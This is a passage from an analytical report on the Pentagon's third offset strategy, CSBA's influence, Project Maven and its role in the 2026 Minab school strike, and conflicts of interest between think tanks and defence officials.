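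Martinage argued that Chinese interceptors could fly 600 to 900 nautical miles from base and return, so American tankers would have to stay 750 to 1,000 nautical miles back. As Tirpak (2014) recounts in *Aperture*, that was farther than the F-22, the F-35 or the Navy's F/A-18 could fly to a target and back without refueling. On those figures, none of them could attack targets in China. Submarines could still get close, but many were due to retire. Martinage calculated in a set of slides, *Exploiting U.S. Long-Term Advantages to Restore U.S. Global Power Projection Capability*, that the fleet's undersea payload capacity in 2028 would be only 38 percent of its 2014 level.

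Martinage's answer was a "global surveillance and strike network". It would link aircraft, submarines and ground-based missiles so that the United States could find and attack targets almost anywhere within hours, or perhaps minutes, without relying on nearby bases. It would also keep working if an enemy attacked American satellites. He wanted the Pentagon to buy or develop:

- the planned Long-Range Strike Bomber, sooner and in larger numbers than the 80 to 100 then intended
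- a stealthy drone for long surveillance flights, comparable to the Global Hawk
- a stealthy carrier drone that could carry 3,000 to 4,000 pounds and fly for eight to ten hours without refueling
- a larger Air Force version with twice the payload and a 12-hour endurance
- attack submarines with 40 strike missiles instead of 12, and unmanned undersea vehicles to support them
- missile containers that the Navy could tow into position or leave on the seabed for months
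- railguns and lasers that could shoot down missiles more cheaply than interceptors
- land-based missiles with which ground forces could protect allied coasts and airspace

If refueled in flight, the combat drones could stay up for more than 48 hours and hunt mobile missile launchers. Drones could also relay messages if satellites failed. Martinage counted the carrier drone, the Air Force drone and the towed missile container among the network's five most versatile elements, and nobody was developing them.

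He proposed paying for this with fewer crewed fighters, fewer destroyers and fewer Army brigades. The Navy would lose at least one aircraft carrier and possibly the F-35C, the carrier version of the F-35. The Marines would lose their new Amphibious Combat Vehicle. He also wanted to close surplus bases and limit medical and retirement costs.

The carrier drone was supposed to pay for itself. The Navy buys enough of each aircraft for roughly ten air wings, because pilots have to train all year. Drones do not need those training flights, so Martinage thought the Navy could buy about half as many and fly them mostly on deployment. He cited an unpublished Northrop Grumman study that estimated savings of $16 billion to $56 billion over the fleet's life. The training argument makes sense, but Northrop Grumman, the maker of the X-47B and now a CSBA sponsor, had an interest in the result, so the estimate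 needed an independent check.

Much of the list was familiar from the 2001 wargame report and from Ehrhard and Work's case for the carrier drone.

### Whether Martinage's report shaped the policy

The dates are evidence against it. Work and his aides had drawn up a plan for the initiative by June 2014. In early August he called publicly for a third offset strategy in a speech at the National Defense University. CNAS discussed the speech on August 13 in *Can America Maintain Its Military-Technology Edge?* (2014). On September 3 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced that he had asked Work to develop a "game-changing" offset strategy. Inside Defense reported that CSBA commissioned Martinage's report at least partly in response. The report came out less than eight weeks after Hagel's speech, and Martinage quoted both Hagel and Work in its foreword.

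Work may even have helped produce it. A person directly involved told Aviation Week that Work and his senior advisers had led the drafting (*New Strategy Would Cut F-35s, Boost Bombers and UAVs*, 2014). Martinage, who had served under Work at the Navy, said he could "neither confirm nor deny" the extent of Work's involvement. Pentagon officials also suggested to Tirpak that Work had strongly influenced the analysis. These sources are anonymous, but they agree, and Martinage passed up an easy chance to deny their account. If they were right, Work was using his old think tank to float cuts that he could not safely propose himself as deputy secretary.

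On November 15 Hagel signed a memo that created the Defense Innovation Initiative and put Work in charge of it. In a speech the same day, Hagel said he expected the initiative to develop into a third offset strategy. He did not adopt Martinage's network as the plan, and he stressed that new technology mattered only in combination with new ways of fighting.

The next budget overlapped with Martinage's list. In January 2015 Work said it would include money for unmanned undersea vehicles, advanced sea mines, railguns and high-energy lasers. But the Pentagon had begun preparing that budget the previous August, and programs for several of these weapons already existed. Work also turned down the stealthy carrier drone in late 2015. Martinage's report is therefore best read as elaborating a policy already announced, with CSBA filling in hardware and costs that Work and Hagel had left vague.

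The two men also had different aims. Martinage told Small Wars Journal that the strategy should focus narrowly on restoring America's ability to send conventional forces overseas, and that the effort was starting a decade late. Work wanted to reestablish the country's "overall deterrent position", as he put it in *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), which included nuclear deterrence.

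### How Work moved the bureaucracy

The RAND history is the fullest account of what Work did inside the Pentagon. Gentile and colleagues wrote it for the military's Joint History and Research Office and relied mainly on interviews with participants, many of whom had worked for him. They warn about the limits of memory. Their descriptions of committees and procedures are probably reliable, but their interviewees' views of how much those committees achieved deserve more caution.

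Work's June 2014 plan had five "lines of effort". He wanted the government to treat China and Russia as competitors, and the services to write new concepts for fighting them. He revived a 1970s research planning program to look for promising technology and planned to use wargames to assess it. Finally, the Pentagon would decide which new weapons to reveal to deter an enemy and which to hide until a war.

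To push this agenda, Work set up the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, which he led with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and O'Sullivan. Every three months it brought together 15 to 20 senior people from the services, the regional commands and the intelligence agencies. Between its meetings, a group of colonels and civilians of similar rank, the "Breakfast Club", met twice a month at 8:30 on Wednesday mornings to prepare the panel's agenda, work through drafts and check Work's speeches. One of these speeches was his September 2015 address in London, in which he warned that the American lead in guided munitions was eroding, as Moon (2015) reported in *Work Calls for Third Offset Strategy to Bolster Future of Warfighting*.

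Work had more direct influence over spending. The Pentagon's cost analysis office conducted "strategic portfolio reviews" for him, which compared ways of dealing with A2/AD forces and led to decisions about what to buy. One recurring problem was how to pass targeting information between services. The Army, for instance, might be unable to get its own sensors close enough to a defended coast and would need another service's aircraft to find targets for its missiles. Work wanted the office to concentrate on such questions, and he rejected its proposal to study suicide among service members.

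He applied the same method to wargames. In a memo of February 9, 2015, he complained that the Pentagon's ability to test ideas this way had withered. He and Paul Selva, who became vice chairman that July, moved some of the services' wargaming money into a central fund. Anyone could apply for a grant, but recipients had to put their preliminary findings in a shared archive. Until then the services had mostly kept their results to themselves. The Office of Net Assessment helped choose the games and led those that looked more than 15 years ahead. CSBA had practiced and promoted wargaming for two decades, and the fund is perhaps the clearest case of Work establishing a CSBA practice in the Pentagon.

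The Strategic Capabilities Office is often associated with Work, but Ashton Carter created it in 2012, when he was deputy secretary. The office finds new uses for existing weapons. It adapted the Navy's SM-6 anti-aircraft missile so that it can also sink ships, and it worked on swarms of very small drones. Its budget reportedly rose from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016.

Carter became defense secretary in February 2015, and two months later he proposed a Pentagon outpost in Silicon Valley, the Defense Innovation Unit–Experimental. After a difficult first year he replaced the unit's director, and its staff learned to award contracts in about 60 days. In one project, engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built small drones for the Navy SEALs under a $1.5 million contract. One drone blew open a door, and a second flew in to map the room and locate the people inside.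 The unit was modeled on In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm founded by the CIA. Work had his own arrangement with In-Q-Tel, and he said in a speech published by the U.S. Department of Defense that only he, O'Sullivan and the vice chairman could decide how to invest the money.

For 2017 the Pentagon requested about $3.6 billion for research connected with the third offset, a small part of its total request of more than $580 billion. It planned to spend about $18 billion on the research over five years. Work and Carter were starting projects that a later administration would have to expand.

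### Resistance and the objection to relying on technology

Many officials assumed they could outlast Work. Selva recalled that they thought they had heard the same ideas before, first as the "revolution in military affairs" and later as "transformation". Ylli Bajraktari, one of Work's aides, said that only about a third of the Breakfast Club's members believed in the project at first. The White House also resisted describing China as a potential adversary until the end of the Obama administration.

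The services had a more practical reason to object. They feared that money for new technology would come out of brigades, squadrons and ships, and Martinage's list of cuts probably did not reassure them. Work thought they cared too much about the size of their forces and too little about what those forces could do. Jim McCarthy, a retired officer who handled the matter for the Navy, replied that the Navy agreed about the threat but still had to operate the fleet it had. To free up a large amount of money, it would have to give up a mission, as Britain's Royal Navy had done when it went without carrier aviation for a time. Work had no good answer to this, since he could not reduce the services' missions himself.

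Critics also said the plan relied too much on technology. Work replied that technology was "never, never the final answer" and that the military had to build new concepts and organizations around it. In October 2016 he said the real focus was deterring wars, according to Roll Call's *U.S. Defense Deputy Secretary* (2016). He also came to regret the label, telling RAND's interviewers that the plainer "Defense Innovation Initiative" might have provoked less opposition.

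His reply answers the charge that he only wanted gadgets, and it is close to what Krepinevich had written about doctrine and organization in 1992. It does not address the harder problem that rivals might acquire the same technology. By Work's own account, the second offset succeeded because the Soviet Union could not copy it. Companies with customers all over the world were now developing artificial intelligence, and Work and Brimley had warned in *20YY* that other countries might adopt it faster than the Pentagon. Matt Turpin, who advised two vice chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, was also worried about Chinese theft of American technology and China's place in the supply chain. An official quoted in the RAND history said that pulling ahead was nearly impossible "if the Chinese were in the car with us."

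## What lasted after Work left office, 2017–2026

Work left the Pentagon in July 2017, six months into the Trump administration, and the committees he had built lasted about another year. Patrick Shanahan, the former Boeing executive who replaced him, chaired the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel only once. The panel last met in June or July 2018, and the Breakfast Club ended too. Defense Secretary James Mattis dropped the "third offset" label. He told Selva that the third offset was a method for getting new capabilities, which others could then use to build strategies.

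Two offices associated with the third offset did better, though Carter had created both. In August 2018 Shanahan made the Silicon Valley outpost permanent and removed "Experimental" from its name. In 2019 Pentagon officials tried to move the Strategic Capabilities Office into DARPA, but Congress refused and put it under the deputy secretary, as Gentile and colleagues recount.

### The 2018 National Defense Strategy

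Mattis announced a new NDS in January 2018, the first in a decade, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018). It put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism, roughly the reverse of the 2008 strategy that Mahnken had drafted. It also listed artificial intelligence and autonomy among the most important technologies and acknowledged that much of the innovation came from private companies.

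Work regards the National Defense Strategy (NDS) as essentially the third offset. Elbridge Colby, who helped lead the drafting as a deputy assistant secretary, largely agrees. He told RAND's interviewers that the Pentagon "could not have had the NDS without the Third Offset", although he thought the strategy was broader and less focused on technology. Colby is a better witness on this than Work's former aides because he was giving the third offset credit he could have claimed for himself. In his 2019 *Testimony before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, he had called the strategy a "fundamental shift" in the armed forces' orientation. Both descriptions can be true, since Work's circle had made the shift some years before the services did.

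Gentile and colleagues at RAND found that the third offset did not, in its few years, produce weapons that canceled out Chinese and Russian advances, and they thought it too early to say whether it ever would. They credit it with changing how the Pentagon thought about great-power competition and about working with industry. In their summary they call the 2018 NDS "proof" of its influence, but in their conclusion they concede that nobody can show a direct link. The conclusion is sounder, because Russia had seized Crimea in 2014, China had built military bases on artificial islands, and Trump had campaigned on confronting China. Any administration might have rewritten the strategy after that. The case that CSBA influenced the document is weaker still, because it depends on Work as the link between them.

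Selva worried that a later defense secretary could discard ideas that existed mainly in a strategy document. The Biden administration's 2022 strategy kept China as the top priority. The 2026 strategy, written while Colby was under secretary of defense for policy, put defense of the American homeland ahead of deterring China.

### Project Maven

Work's most lasting act was a short memo he signed on April 26, 2017, less than three months before he left office. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017) created a team to bring machine learning into military intelligence faster. The team's first task was to help analysts in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), who had far more drone video from Iraq and Syria than they could watch.

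Under the memo, the team would organize the labeling of data, which means marking the objects in thousands of images so that an algorithm can learn to recognize them. It would then buy, adapt or write algorithms to detect and classify objects in new video and alert an analyst. It would also find the computing power to run them and fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day "sprints." Work wanted monthly reports, with the first due within five days.

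He placed the project under the under secretary of defense for intelligence, the post Vickers had held until 2015. It began with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran it day to day, said the immediate aim was to detect 38 classes of objects, the Department of Defense reported that summer.

Work's memo covered intelligence analysis. He planned to extend the technology to other intelligence work if the first sprints succeeded, and he gave the team no authority over weapons or strikes. But much of the drone video supported a bombing campaign, so the project was closely connected to targeting.

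The military began using Maven's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, five months after Work left office. The date comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026).

Google was an early contractor on Project Maven. Its employees learned of the work within a year. Their objections drew an obscure intelligence program into a public argument over whether technology companies should build algorithms for war, as SDQuebec's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018) describes. Several thousand employees signed a protest letter, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. Work was openly critical. He argued that the employees had considered the lives the technology might take but ignored those it might save, and he pointed out that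 Google was running an artificial intelligence center in China.

Palantir, a data analysis company, stepped in and built the Maven Smart System. People now usually mean this product when they say "Maven", and it does much more than the 2017 project. It combines drone video, satellite images, radar and text on one screen. Military staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the system, and a year later raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

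Work founded a small team to search video. Later officials and Palantir turned that effort into a system for choosing and striking targets. The system fits his aim of using artificial intelligence throughout the battle network, but he did not design it or write the rules for its use.

Warnings came well before 2026. During the 2019 raid on ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm laborers driving home, but the military rejected his claim.

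Shabibi also found that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there. This casts doubt on any claim that the software made strikes safer, but it does not prove that Maven caused the increase, because the military keeps secret which strikes used it and the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

### The Minab school strike

Maven's largest test came on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

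On the first day, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States, counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. O'Connor puts the toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

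President Trump has not accepted responsibility. In June he said, "I don't think it was us," and that he had not read the Pentagon's report, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Several news organizations have cited American officials who said the United States was responsible. Investigators sent their findings to U.S. Central Command in April, KEYT reported, but the Pentagon had not published them by late November.

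The press accounts agree that the error began with outdated target records. The school stood on a former part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed that someone had since added walls and a separate entrance, but the military's records still listed the site as a Guard facility. The Decoder, summarizing other outlets, reported that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

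Accounts differ over how much the software contributed. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people, not artificial intelligence. Investigators examined whether artificial intelligence models or other data programs had caused the mistake. The New York Times (2026) noted that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes a fuller account that Bloomberg had obtained by October from people involved in the internal review. According to that account, Maven took in the outdated record and listed the school among its recommended targets. Some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site.

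The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes further than the article, which lists reliance on Palantir's system as one of several contributing causes. The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People failed to correct the record, Maven passed the error on very quickly, and other people failed to catch it. It is still unknown whether a slower process would have caught the error, and the unpublished findings may not settle the question.

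David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a person made the final decision. If so, the strike met the condition Work had set as deputy secretary, that a human should decide when to fire. That condition offers little protection if the person has minutes to check a long list and trusts the system that produced it. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk was failing to check results afterwards, whoever made the decision. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now also uses artificial intelligence to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

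The war also tested the idea that faster targeting wins wars. By July, according to sources cited by Axios, the head of Central Command had told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. But Iran is much weaker than China or Russia, the two opponents Work had in mind, so the war provides little evidence about whether his strategy would deter them.

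### Work's later views on autonomous weapons

Work kept his influence over artificial intelligence policy after leaving office. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Work was vice chairman. Ylli Bajraktari, Work's former aide, ran the staff. In its final report in March 2021, the commission urged the Pentagon to be ready to use artificial intelligence across its operations by 2025. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that China and Russia would honor one, but wanted only humans to be able to authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

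Work went a little further than he had in office. In January 2021 he said that autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes than people, for instance by identifying targets more accurately, and that the United States had a "moral imperative" to at least investigate this. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots replied that such talk would encourage an arms race. In a CNAS paper that April, Work proposed principles for using these weapons in combat that would keep human commanders responsible for the decision to use them.

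This is a change of emphasis more than a reversal. In office he had presented autonomous fire as a narrow exception, but by 2021 he was treating it as a possible way to reduce civilian deaths. He said this was a hypothesis that could be tested, and Maven's record so far does not support it. However, Maven is a different kind of system because it recommends targets to people and does not fire on the targets itself.

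Work and Schmidt returned to the larger strategy in December 2022 with a proposal called "Offset-X", which they described as "a technology-centered strategic approach" (quoted in 19FortyFive, 2022). It was a successor to the third offset, but Work was now promoting it from outside the government.

### CSBA under Mahnken

Mahnken has worked from outside the Pentagon for longer, having held no post there since he took over CSBA. Congress has twice had him review the Pentagon's strategy, as a member of the Commissions on the National Defense Strategy that reported in 2018 and 2024. Commissioners cannot order anything, but they get access to officials and classified briefings, and Congress has already asked for their conclusions.

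The 2018 commission warned that the United States might struggle to win, or might lose, a war against China or Russia. It recommended raising defense spending by 3 to 5 percent a year above inflation. Mattis and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had already asked for growth of about that size, so the figure did not originate with CSBA. Budgets over the next few years fell short of it.

The 2024 commission recommended forces large enough for simultaneous conflicts in several regions. Mahnken had made a similar argument weeks earlier in a *Foreign Affairs* article calling for a strategy covering Asia, Europe and the Middle East. His influence is easier to see in this recommendation, although the commission had eight members and agreed on its report unanimously. The Pentagon did not adopt the recommendation, and in the 2026 NDS it instead asked allies to take on more of their own defense.

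*Tightening the Chain* (2019), by Mahnken and three colleagues, proposed stationing ground troops with anti-ship missiles along the islands from Japan to the Philippines, supported by aircraft and ships farther back. Martinage had put land-based missiles on his list in 2014. Of CSBA's proposals in these years, the 2019 plan best matches later policy. In 2020 the Marine Corps announced that it would give up its tanks and buy truck-mounted anti-ship missiles for much the same purpose, and in 2024 the Army took a new missile launcher to the Philippines.

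General David Berger, the Marine commandant, pushed this recommendation into the budget when no CSBA alumnus was in office to do so. RAND had also published a study of land-based anti-ship missiles in the western Pacific in 2013, before either CSBA report. CSBA probably helped make the idea respectable, but it is hard to show that it did more.

Other proposals did worse. The Navy stopped developing the railgun in 2021, and it did not give up an aircraft carrier to pay for Martinage's network. A decade after Martinage had asked for a larger fleet of the Air Force's new bomber, the service still said it planned for "at least 100".

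### The revolving door

These careers raise concerns about conflicts of interest. The Pentagon pays CSBA for research, and some of the researchers later run parts of the Pentagon, where they can favor their old ideas and employer. Some then take money from companies that sell the weapons. Raytheon elected Work to its board in August 2017, within weeks of his departure. The company makes the SM-6 missile, which the Strategic Capabilities Office had adapted during his tenure. Vickers joined the board of the American arm of BAE Systems, another large contractor.

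Neither man is unusual. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the 14 largest defense contractors employed more than 1,700 recent former Pentagon officials in 2019.

Defenders reply that few people understand these subjects, and that if the Pentagon refused to hire anyone who had studied them under contract, it would have to hire amateurs. Work's military service and research were good reasons to appoint him. CSBA names its sponsors, and ethics law bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances. It also bars former senior officials from lobbying their old department for at least a year. In December 2017, Congress lengthened that period to two years for the most senior officers and civilians, too late to cover Work.

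The defense based on expertise is strong, but the one based on ethics rules is weaker because those rules govern contracts, lobbying and personal finances. They don't stop a company from hiring a former official for what he knows, and no rule could stop an official from agreeing with his former colleagues. Disclosure also falls short, because without the amounts, readers cannot check whether CSBA's recommendations follow the interests of its largest sponsors.

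The evidence on whether sponsors influenced CSBA's work is mixed. Martinage took his savings estimate for the carrier drone from Northrop Grumman, a current sponsor, but Lockheed Martin, also a current sponsor, could have lost the F-35C under the cuts he proposed. No public evidence shows that a sponsor changed a CSBA finding.

A subtler and more plausible bias is toward seeing China as a serious military threat. CSBA's sponsors disagree about which weapons to buy, but almost all of them gain when Washington sees China that way and spends accordingly. A think tank that doubted the threat would probably have found fewer of these sponsors. CSBA's view of China may still be correct, and its analysts held it in the 1990s, when it was much less fashionable.

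The arrangement has come under strain since 2025. In March of that year Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, had its staff reassigned and asked for a plan to rebuild it in line with his priorities. The office had critics in Congress, notably Senator Charles Grassley, who questioned what its research contracts produced. In July the Pentagon suspended its officials' participation in think tank events while it reviewed the practice.

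CSBA had reported healthy income for 2024, before either decision, so those figures cannot show what the changes cost it. None of the five men discussed at the start of this report is known to hold a senior post in the current Pentagon. Colby, the official there whose ideas draw most clearly on Work's, came from CNAS.
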